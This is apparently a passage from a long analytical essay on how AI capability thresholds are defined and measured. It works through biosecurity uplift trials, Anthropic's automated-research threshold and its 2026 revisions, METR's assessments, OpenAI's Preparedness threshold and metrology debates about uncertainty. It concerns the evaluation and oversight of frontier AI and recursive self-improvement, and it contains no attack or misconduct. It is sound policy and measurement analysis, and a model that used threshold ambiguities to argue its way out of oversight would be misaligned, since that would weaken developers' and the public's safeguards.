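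Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or about 18%. The novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, repeats the phrase "4.16 times more accurate", and a reader who set a limit at a fourfold increase in accuracy would wrongly conclude from it that the limit had been passed.

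Measuring uplift as a ratio rather than a difference also changes which tasks show the most uplift. On a virology test in the same study, scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, a ratio of 5.4 and a difference of 23 points. On one programming task they rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, a smaller ratio (4.7) but a larger difference (61 points). On another programming task both groups scored zero, so the difference was zero and the ratio was undefined.

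The laboratory trial shows the same pattern. The largest gain in percentage points was in cell culture, where success rose from 55.3% to 68.8%, but the largest relative gain was in RNA measurement, where success rose from 6.6% to 10.4%. Even the cell-culture result alone can accurately be described as 25% more successes, 30% fewer failures, or 79% higher odds of success.

To see how the scale affects a verdict, consider two hypothetical policy limits: an increase of 10 percentage points in the success rate and a doubling of that rate. Under both, the verdict is "crossed" if the whole 95% interval lies above the limit, "not crossed" if it all lies below, and "open" otherwise. The table applies both limits to the results of Hong and colleagues and, in the last row, to the combined result of Zhang and colleagues. "Partial" refers to an intermediate milestone that the researchers chose in advance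 for each task.

| Outcome | Success without AI, then with AI | Difference in points, and verdict at +10 | Ratio, and verdict at 2 | Average days saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks | 6.6%, 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9): not crossed | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62): open | −0.1 (−1.5 to 1.3) |
| Cell culture | 55.3%, 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1): open | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62): not crossed | 6.0 (1.0 to 11.1) |
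| Cell culture, partial | 64.5%, 75.3% | +10.9 (−4 to 25): open | 1.17 (0.95 to 1.46): not crossed | |
| DNA assembly | 18.4%, 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2): not crossed | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69): not crossed | −0.4 (−2.3 to 1.5) |
| DNA assembly, partial | 23.7%, 28.6% | +4.9 (−9 to 19): open | 1.21 (0.71 to 2.06): open | |
| Virus production | 11.8%, 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8): open | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29): open | 1.4 (−1.2 to 4.0) |
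| Virus production, partial | 13.2%, 13.0% | −0.2 (−11 to 11): open | 0.99 (0.44 to 2.19): open | |
| RNA measurement | 6.6%, 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4): open | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43): open | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |
| RNA measurement, partial | 9.2%, 18.2% | +9.0 (−2 to 20): open | 1.97 (0.87 to 4.55): open | |
| Computer-based tasks, combined | About 5%, over 17% | About +12 (7 to 22): open | About 3.5 (2.4 to 5.3): crossed | |

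The intervals in the last row are approximate because they are converted from the published odds ratios, assuming that accuracy without AI is exactly 5%.

The two limits give different verdicts in four of the ten rows. For the three central tasks, the data rule out a gain of 10 points but not a doubling. For cell culture, they rule out a doubling but not a gain of 10 points. These differences arise mostly from how many people succeed without AI. If few do, even a doubling adds only a few points. In cell culture, 55.3% succeed without AI, so even a rise to 100% would give a ratio of only 1.8. Under a policy that required a doubling, no model could cross the threshold on that task, however good it was.

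The limits agree in the other six rows, but this is not very reassuring. Five of those verdicts are "open" on both scales because the intervals are too wide to settle them. Finished DNA assembly is the only row where the data rule out both a gain of 10 points and a doubling.

### Finished work, partial progress and time

For two tasks, the sign of the effect depends on whether partial progress counts. In DNA assembly, people with AI models reached the milestone more often than people without them but finished the task less often. In virus production, they finished more often but reached the milestone about equally often, with a difference just below zero. The virus milestone tested a different property of the sample than the final test did, so people could pass the final test without reaching the milestone. In the group with AI models, 14 people passed the final test and only 10 reached the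 milestone. All four differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that AI models help with one stage and hinder another. Still, an evaluator who reported only the milestone could give a different impression from one who reported only completion.

Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into a total of 22 smaller steps. The group with AI models had the higher completion rate on every step except the last one in DNA assembly. In a statistical model of how far people progressed, the probability that AI access helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is moderately good evidence of a benefit that the main outcome does not show.

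Whether such progress counts as help depends partly on how much time the threshold allows. Someone who gets two steps further and then stops has not made a weapon, but Hong and colleagues point out that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. The trial cannot confirm this because the researchers observed participants for only eight weeks, whereas Anthropic's earlier wording gave attackers up to a year.

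Time savings are clearest in cell culture. The six-day figure is the difference between the two groups' average times. People who never succeeded are counted as having taken the whole study period, so the figure reflects both how quickly people succeeded and how many did. Another measure, the time by which half the group had succeeded, was 31 days with AI models and 45 without. For the three central tasks combined, there was no time saving.

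The verdict can depend even on how "time taken" is measured. In the preliminary pipetting exercise, half the people with AI models had succeeded after about two days, compared with about three days for the others. This advantage was statistically significant in a test that compares the whole course of successes over time (P = 0.016, where P is the chance of a result at least this favourable if AI made no difference). People with AI models were about three days faster on average, but the uncertainty interval ran from 10 days saved to almost 4 days lost, so by that measure the result was inconclusive.

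The verdict also depends on how people who gave up are counted. The main analysis included all 153 participants and treated the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. By that count, the cell-culture result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended regularly, success rose from 62.5% to 79.7%, which was significant (P = 0.025). A determined attacker presumably resembles these regular attendees more than the average person given a model. However, those who stayed in the group with the model may have differed from those who stayed in the group without it, so the second comparison loses some of random assignment's protection against bias.

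### What better experiments could settle

Some of the disagreement about uplift arises because the laboratory trial was too small for its main question, not because of definitions. Hong and colleagues chose the sample size expecting 18.8% of people to complete the central tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. With the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance would require roughly 440 people in each group instead of 76 or 77. Such a trial would be expensive, but it would narrow the interval in the first row of the table.

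A later analysis combined information from all five tasks, which raised the estimated ratio for the central tasks from 0.79 to 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated effect changed direction even though the definition of success stayed the same. The new estimate uses evidence from tasks on which the AI group did better, on the assumption that the model's effects on different tasks are related. More data would show whether that assumption is right.

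For a "typical" task of this kind, the combined analysis gave a ratio of 1.42, with an upper bound of 2.62. This interval overlaps slightly with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose lower bound of 2.63 is an odds ratio and converts to an ordinary ratio of about 2.4. The two studies' ratios describe different tasks, so they need not agree.

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so model age explains little of the contrast between them. Safeguards don't explain it either, because the study that left them on found the larger effect. The most obvious remaining difference is the task, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This seems plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants and time limits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task.

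The age of the models does matter when applying the results to current ones. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyses the laboratory trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. It examines the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to choose suitable materials and a method before doing any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the other 44 had failed during the hands-on work.

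The participants' notebooks showed that many people had requested several candidate materials and then used the wrong ones, and a few had used the wrong method. Only 29 had made both choices correctly in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 out of 56). The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect more uplift in future trials. Their prediction is reasonable, but these counts cover only the group with AI models, so they can't be used to calculate a corrected uplift figure.

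Weak prompting is harder to classify. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI models never uploaded an image for analysis. In the computer-based study, the models alone often outscored novices working with them, for example by 49% to 25% on a collection of molecular-biology questions. The novices evidently didn't use the models as well as they could have. Better training could show how much they missed, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models perform better with poor prompts. Even so, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better at cell culture.

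Whether poor prompting should count depends on how the threshold is defined, which experiments cannot settle. If the threshold concerns what typical novices achieve with a model, their poor prompts are part of what is being measured, but if it concerns what a model can do for a motivated attacker with months to practise, the same prompts make the measured uplift too low.

### Does hands-on skill belong in the task?

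The longest-running dispute about these studies concerns "tacit knowledge", meaning skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. People disagree about how hard this skill is to learn, which is a factual question, and also about which task a threshold should refer to. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, a test of written plans or computer-based work omits the most important part of the task. If novices can learn the skill fairly easily, planning and choosing the right method may be the main obstacles, and a computer-based test covers much of the relevant task.

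Hong and colleagues give reasons to include hands-on work. Models did very well on written biology tests when the trial began, yet novices who had those models were no more likely to complete the central tasks than novices who didn't. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The Frontier Model Forum adds that better information may not be enough if people lack a laboratory or cannot obtain dangerous materials. On this view, even the laboratory trial was too narrow, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one process.

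Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that critics use one term for very different skills. They write that novices can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but think the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. As evidence that such skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly biological engineering competition. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence about a novice working alone, since most students have teachers and a working laboratory.

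The trial's results partly support both sides. More than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at cell culture without a teacher, which supports Jia and colleagues. This surprised Hong and colleagues, who had expected the task to depend heavily on tacit skill. But few people in either group completed virus production, and hardly anyone completed all three central tasks. These low completion rates are harder to interpret after the reanalysis, which found that many failures in DNA assembly followed a wrong choice people made before starting the hands-on work.

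How much the dispute over tacit skill matters also depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI model raises the chance of a sound plan from 5% to 17%, and that one person in ten with a sound plan can carry it out, with or without the model. The chance of completing the whole task then rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. The difference shrinks from 12 percentage points to 1.2, but the ratio is still 3.4. Someone who defines significant help as a doubling could accept that tacit skill stops nine people in ten and still conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, while someone who requires a gain of 10 percentage points would conclude that it hasn't.

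## What happened when Anthropic tried to define its AI research threshold precisely?

If a policy states whether its limit is a doubling or a gain of 10 percentage points, readers don't have to guess which it means. Anthropic's automated-research threshold does specify a doubling. The company reaches the threshold if AI doubles the pace of AI progress or could replace the company's research staff. Anthropic wrote this definition in February 2026 and revised it in April and July. Yet it reported on November 9 that its newest model had not met the threshold, and on November 10 that the company itself had met it.

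### Three wordings in five months

An earlier threshold, AI R&D-4, covered AI able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Version 3.0 of the policy followed two weeks later. It tied the threshold to the overall pace of progress, specifically to whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This wording gave a baseline period and a factor of two, but readers pointed out that it needed clarifying. "Progress" could mean the growth of AI capabilities or the output of researchers. Version 3.1, on April 2, chose the first meaning and excluded "doubling the productivity of researchers". Anthropic's website describes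 this as a clarification that doesn't significantly change the policy, but the policy's own changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

Another dispute that spring was mostly about evidence. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate because the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR based its agreement on later evidence, such as its own evaluations of the model. A better survey would have met most of METR's objections without any change to the policy. But METR also objected to the argument's scope, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that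 AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Version 3.4, on July 8, addressed a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI progress is steady or slowing but Anthropic estimates that it would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces AI that speeds it up further. If other factors keep slowing progress about as much as AI speeds it up, there may be good reason to expect the existing trend to continue. In the same changelog entry, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

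Under the current wording, Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", and it has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
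- The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed, in the absence of significant AI contributions to the research.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, as opposed to factors such as more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

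Most of the argument since August has been about acceleration, not replacement.

### What has to double

A footnote in the policy explains that "double the rate of progress" means as much progress in one year as in two years at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows 3× a year and the efficiency of algorithms also improves 3×, so "effective" computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9×. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81×, and double the rate therefore means about 81× in a single year. It is tempting to double the 9 and arrive at 18×. But this kind of growth multiplies from year to year, so the right way to compare two rates is by their logarithms:

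log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3

Growth of 18× in a year equals only 1.3 years of progress at the baseline rate. Someone who used 18× as the threshold for doubling would conclude that the pace had doubled when it had risen by about a third.

The same example shows how much the April revision mattered. If computing power keeps growing 3× a year, better algorithms have to supply the other 27×. At the ordinary rate of 3× a year, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates 2.5 to 3 times the ordinary rate, and then considers how much faster researchers would have to work to reach it. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double the rate of discovery. In Cotra's deliberately simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the rate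 of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate therefore takes 3² = 9 times the labour.

Under the reading that Anthropic excluded, doubling researchers' productivity would have been enough to meet the threshold. In the same model, researchers who are twice as productive make discoveries √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. Algorithms then improve about 4.7× a year instead of 3×, effective computing power grows about 14× instead of 9×, and overall progress is 1.2 times the baseline rate. The same sentence in version 3.0 could therefore describe a company whose researchers were either twice or nine times as productive.

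Cotra thinks the actual figure at Anthropic may have been around ten by November, because the easiest discoveries have already been made and a faster pace takes more and more labour to sustain. She calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about 12, but METR had warned in its May review that calibrated answers are difficult to get from surveys of this kind. Even if both figures are several times too high, Anthropic would still have crossed the threshold under the excluded reading.

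The policy also doesn't specify an index for "aggregate capabilities". Anthropic uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That score doesn't necessarily rise in step with effective computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of 9× growth adds 15 points. A year of 81× growth would add 30 points if every 9× increase added the same amount, but it might add only 24 if the tests had too few hard questions left. The index would then show a speedup of 1.6 in a year that meets the footnote's definition of a doubling.

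Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model, looks further ahead on one of the company's measures than on another. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, that the model was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it many general skills. The research test better fits the threshold's purpose, although the index is a more literal measure of "aggregate capabilities".

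### Faster than what?

Invented numbers can again illustrate the case that Anthropic settled in July. Suppose the pace of progress was 1.0 before AI contributed much. Some years later it is still 1.0, but without AI it would have fallen to 0.4, perhaps because the easy discoveries have run out. Compared with the past, the speedup is 1.0/1.0 = 1.0. Compared with the same year without AI, it is 1.0/0.4 = 2.5. Both figures are correct, so more data could not show which one to use. Version 3.4 requires a doubling on both comparisons, so the threshold has not been crossed in this example.

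Anthropic's purpose supports this choice, since nothing is accelerating in the example. However, a comparison with the past can miss signs of a coming acceleration. AI already accounts for 0.6 of the 1.0, and if its contribution doubles to 1.2 the next year while the rest falls to 0.3, the total jumps to 1.5. Comparing with a year without AI gives an earlier warning, but it requires estimating something that nobody can observe.

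Anthropic has also dropped the dates from the baseline. Version 3.0 named the years 2018 to 2024. The current version uses the fastest extended progress, over at least three model generations, that the company observed before AI contributed significantly, so someone must decide when AI's contribution became significant. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year until 2023, by 15 points a year in 2024 and 2025, and now rises by 27 points a year. The speedup is 2.7 if AI's contribution was already significant in 2024, and 1.8 if it became significant only in 2026.

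The three-generation requirement applies only to the baseline. The policy doesn't specify how long the doubled pace must last, so it's unclear whether six months at that pace would count.

### The verdicts from August to November

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the company's models up to July 15. In the public version, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reports that the company said it was less confident in this assessment than before.

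METR received an unredacted version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic still considered it "plausible" that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

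In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, reviewing data on computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current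 acceleration to AI, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica reports 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. The two ranges don't necessarily conflict, because the first is a confidence interval and the second shows how the estimate varies with the method.

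The remaining judgments came within a week. In an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, filed in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's study and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version. The next two documents seem to contradict each other. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day's filing reports a determination that Anthropic has met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

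### Definition, measurement or hidden evidence

The documents of November 9 and November 10 differ because the system card concerns one model, whereas the filing concerns the company's rate of progress, including progress it has not yet made. As Zinner points out, they can both be true. Wide intervals don't explain the contrast, and hidden evidence cannot, because the same company wrote both documents a day apart.

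The policy allows this because it requires Anthropic only to "observe or expect" a doubling, without specifying how soon the doubling must come or how sure the company must be. If the policy is read literally, a company confident of a doubling in 2035 would meet the threshold today. That reading hardly fits the threshold's purpose, but horizons of six months and two years both do. The same forecast could meet the threshold under the two-year horizon and miss it under the six-month one.

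Another problem is that the threshold measures the pace of progress at a company or in a field, but some of the policy's commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross this threshold. For example, Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions. In November the company had crossed the threshold, but its newest released model had not. The wording leaves it unclear whether Anthropic then had a highly capable model.

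Cotra's disagreement with the system card is partly of this kind, because she judged the company's pace over the past year rather than the abilities of one model. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic reached the same verdict as Cotra but based it on expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

METR's figures also give different factors under different readings of the doubling:

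| What is compared | Factor | Verdict from the central figure, at a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current pace with its own earlier pace | About 2.0 | On the limit |
| The same, but with models from other labs in the analysis | 1.4 | Not crossed |
| Anthropic's current pace with the pace it would have now without AI | About 1.7 | Not crossed |
| Researchers' productivity with and without AI (excluded since April) | About 10, by Cotra's estimate | Crossed |

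The second row matters because the policy refers to "the pace of AI progress" without specifying whose progress. The threshold appears in recommendations for the whole industry, which is a reason to count progress at other labs. But Anthropic can observe automation only in its own research, and self-improvement at one company would be dangerous even if the others made no progress.

The third row follows from METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1.0 to 2.0, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors 0.2. Without AI the pace would now be 1.2, and 2.0/1.2 ≈ 1.7. This is a simple way of dividing up the increase, but it shows that the pace can be double what it was in the past and still less than double what it would be now without AI. Version 3.4 seems to require both doublings.

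Anthropic may not mean the second comparison so strictly. If the expected rate already allows for this year's extra staff and computing power, any doubling over it must be due to AI, and the separate condition that the doubling be "substantially" attributable to automation would be redundant. This redundancy suggests that Anthropic means a forecast from past trends, in which case the factor of 2.0 stands. But the July changelog compares actual progress with progress "in the absence of advanced AI tools", which supports the stricter reading.

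The policy is also unclear about how strong the evidence on attribution has to be. It first describes dramatic acceleration as having causes that "likely" relate to automation, but a few lines later it requires only that this be "plausible". METR's tentative 80% would probably meet both standards. In late 2025, when other factors played a larger part, the choice between the two words could have changed the conclusion.

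Measurement uncertainty contributed much more than definitional uncertainty to the dispute about the July models. METR had read Anthropic's private report, and both organisations were discussing figures close to 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with an interval from 1.3 to 3. On a multiplicative scale, the middle of that interval is √(1.3 × 3) ≈ 1.97, which happens to match the figure from the private report. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 48%, compared with 50% for an estimate of exactly 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "plausibly crossed" can therefore both describe a probability close to 50%, although the interval strictly applies to METR's October estimate and not to the one from July.

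The interval, from 1.1 to 2.9, is also wider than the gap between the readings the policy still allows, whose central figures run from 1.4 to 2.0. Before April, when the policy also allowed the reading about researchers' productivity, those figures would have run from 1.4 to about 10. The revisions therefore removed the largest source of definitional uncertainty, and what remains is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The two kinds of uncertainty overlap, though. Part of the interval comes from decisions about how to analyse benchmarks, and because the policy names no index, some of those are also decisions about what "aggregate capabilities" means. Much of METR's evidence also involves tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that the findings may not carry over to more complex work.

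The redactions matter most for judging how much of the acceleration AI caused. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Cotra points out that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Outsiders can examine the claim that progress has doubled, at least on the index, but they have to take the 80% figure on trust. Full publication would let them check it but probably wouldn't end the argument, because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very unsure about it.

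The last condition, that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration, has received less attention. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, according to Lorica. Cotra's argument about diminishing returns gives some reason to doubt further acceleration, since AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to sustain the doubled pace. She still thinks acceleration could compound very quickly. Better forecasts could narrow this disagreement, but the policy doesn't specify what probability counts as "likely".

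Commenting on the August report, Mowshowitz predicted that developers would modify a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. The events of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. Anthropic's July revision removed one way of crossing the threshold, a month before the August report put the factor just below 2. But the reason Anthropic gave in the changelog follows from the threshold's purpose, and in November it announced a crossing that it could have postponed by reading "expect" more narrowly.

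### OpenAI's "generational" improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a comparable threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace has to last for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement and four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

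One criticism is that a single example does not define a generation. OpenAI decides when to give a model a new name, and the step from o1 to o3 was large on some tests and small on others. A company that released smaller updates more often could seem to have faster generations without making faster progress.

OpenAI's framework refers to "equivalent progress", so the names of the models should not matter. Evaluators could take the gain in test scores from o1 to o3 and measure how long OpenAI now needs for a gain of the same size. They would still have to choose the tests, and o3's successors may already have reached the maximum score on many of them. OpenAI, like Anthropic, lacks an index for measuring progress.

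OpenAI's threshold does state roughly how long the acceleration must last, and its limit is a factor of five instead of two. An estimate like METR's for Anthropic, a factor of 2 with an interval from 1.3 to 3, would not cross the threshold under any reading in the table that concerns the pace of progress. With the higher limit, whether the threshold is crossed depends less on both the definition and the measurement, but a company could quadruple its pace of progress without crossing it.

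## Can vagueness in a definition be expressed as a probability?

A 48% chance that Anthropic's pace of progress has more than doubled makes sense only once someone has chosen which pace to compare with which. That choice could itself be treated as uncertain, but it is not clear that the result would be a probability of anything. The arithmetic is easy. One would give each admissible reading of the threshold a weight, combine the weights with the measurement uncertainty, and report the result as a single probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The calculation for the steel shaft did something similar when it gave every diameter in the range the same weight.

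### Doubt about the true value

Metrologists have been arguing about a version of this problem. The current edition of their vocabulary treats measurement uncertainty as a parameter describing a spread of values. In 2015 Antonio Possolo of NIST proposed a different definition, which NIST adopted. According to *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, an article in favour of the change, measurement uncertainty is the doubt that remains about the measurand's true value after a measurement, and a probability distribution describes that doubt completely. A beginner's guide that Stephanie Bell wrote for Britain's national measurement institute in 1999 inspired the idea.

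In 2025 JCGM considered nearly the same wording for the next edition of the vocabulary: "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". The drafters dropped the word "true" only because they thought it redundant.

BIPM (2025), the international bureau that hosts the committee, announced that the new definition was meant to be clearer and more accessible across disciplines. Walter Bich, who convenes the working group responsible for the *Guide*, gave more technical reasons at JCGM's webinar that July. The current definition is hard to distinguish from that of standard uncertainty, which is only one way of expressing uncertainty. It also suits simple measurements better than those with several outputs or those whose result is a category, such as an AI system's classification of an image. Bich added that estimation theory, which underlies most data analysis,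 assumes a unique true value, though he acknowledged on the same slide that "Uniqueness is controversial".

Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, object to the change on three grounds. First, it would make uncertainty a state of mind instead of a mathematical entity, and they question whether any metrologist wants to write an uncertainty budget as a list of doubts. Second, it would tie uncertainty to true values, which people generally cannot know, instead of to the values laboratories report. Third, it would cover only measurands that have a single value, whereas most measurands in daily life have some definitional uncertainty. They agree that "parameter" is too narrow, but would replace it with a broader mathematical term. They argue that if the usual statistical tools need a unique value, metrologists should look for other tools rather than exclude most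 measurands from the concept.

Metrologists have not agreed on which definition to use. Of the roughly 450 people who answered JCGM's questions at the webinar, two-thirds favoured the new definition and half wanted more justification before forming an opinion, so at least one in six did both. Several members of the working group on the vocabulary thought the webinar was one-sided. The draft of the vocabulary's next edition, from ISO/IEC, keeps the old definition. For related terms such as measurement error, it refers to "reference values", which include true values, so that people on either side can use it.

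The first two objections make little difference to AI thresholds, because the calculation is the same whether we call the spread of an estimate a doubt or a parameter. *Truth and Uncertainty at the Crossroads* (Possolo, 2021) likewise treats the older "error" and newer "uncertainty" approaches as complementary. The objection about single values is harder to set aside, because it concerns whether the usual calculation applies.

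### What a probability has to be about

Willink explains in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability* that the statement Pr(*θ* > 2.34) = 0.5, where *θ* is the quantity being measured, is meaningful only if the event in the brackets is well defined. *θ* must therefore have a definite value, even if nobody knows it. The same requirement applies to "there is a 50% chance that the uplift exceeds 10 percentage points." If "the uplift" could mean the improvement over a search engine or over last year's AI model, there is no single *θ* for the probability to be about.

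Kacker (2018) takes a stricter position in *True value and uncertainty in measurement*, arguing that any description of an ordinary measurand is incomplete, so every ordinary measurand has a range of true values. An interval said to contain the true value with 95% probability therefore does not apply to such a measurand. Measurement uncertainty in the *Guide*'s sense still applies, because it concerns only the values people assign.

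Taken literally, this would rule out such intervals for nearly everything people measure. In practice the range is often negligible, but it is not negligible for a capability threshold if the choice of baseline alone changes the uplift from 5 points to 20.

There are several ways to get back to a well-defined event. Willink suggests choosing a "target value", such as the midpoint of the range of values that fit the definition. This works mathematically and is reasonable for a slightly uneven rod. For a threshold, it creates a new definition, and perhaps a strange one. The midpoint between the uplift over a search engine and the uplift over last year's model is a definite number, but it is hard to see why anyone would base safeguards on it.

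A second way is to state one probability for the whole range of baselines. In the third edition of the vocabulary, JCGM defines a coverage interval as one that contains "the set of true quantity values" with a stated probability. For a threshold, the equivalent would be the probability that the uplift exceeds the limit under every admissible baseline.

Bich's slides point to a third, which comes from the *Guide*. If a phenomenon can be represented only by a distribution of values, or by a dependence on some condition, several quantities are needed to describe it. Evaluators would report the uplift over a search engine and the uplift over an older model as separate measurands, each with its own probability of exceeding the limit, and would give no overall figure.

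### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about words

Risk analysts faced the same problem in conservation biology, where laws protect "endangered" species without always defining the word. *A Taxonomy and Treatment of Uncertainty for Ecology and Conservation Biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) separates epistemic uncertainty, which is about facts, from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the language used to describe them. Uncertainty about how many animals are left is epistemic, while uncertainty about whether that number makes the species "endangered" is partly linguistic.

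They divide linguistic uncertainty further, and three of their categories fit the capability thresholds well:

- A *vague* term has borderline cases. An uplift of 0.1 percentage points is not significant and one of 60 points surely is, but somewhere between them it becomes unclear.
- An *ambiguous* term has distinct meanings, as "progress" did in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.
- An *underspecific* statement leaves out detail that the reader needs, such as the baseline in Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons.

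Probability suits some of these better than others. When a word is ambiguous, its author may well have meant one of the meanings, and what the author meant is a fact to which a reader can assign a probability. In March 2026, a reader could reasonably have put 80% on Anthropic having meant AI capabilities by "progress" and not researchers' output, and the clarification in April would have counted as evidence. Probability also works for a missing baseline if the authors had one in mind but did not write it down. If they never considered a baseline, there is no intention to estimate, and the best remedy is to agree on one. Dixson and colleagues describe how national measurement institutes try to agree on the measurand before they compare results.

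Vagueness is the hardest case, since an author can use "significantly" quite deliberately without having any number in mind.

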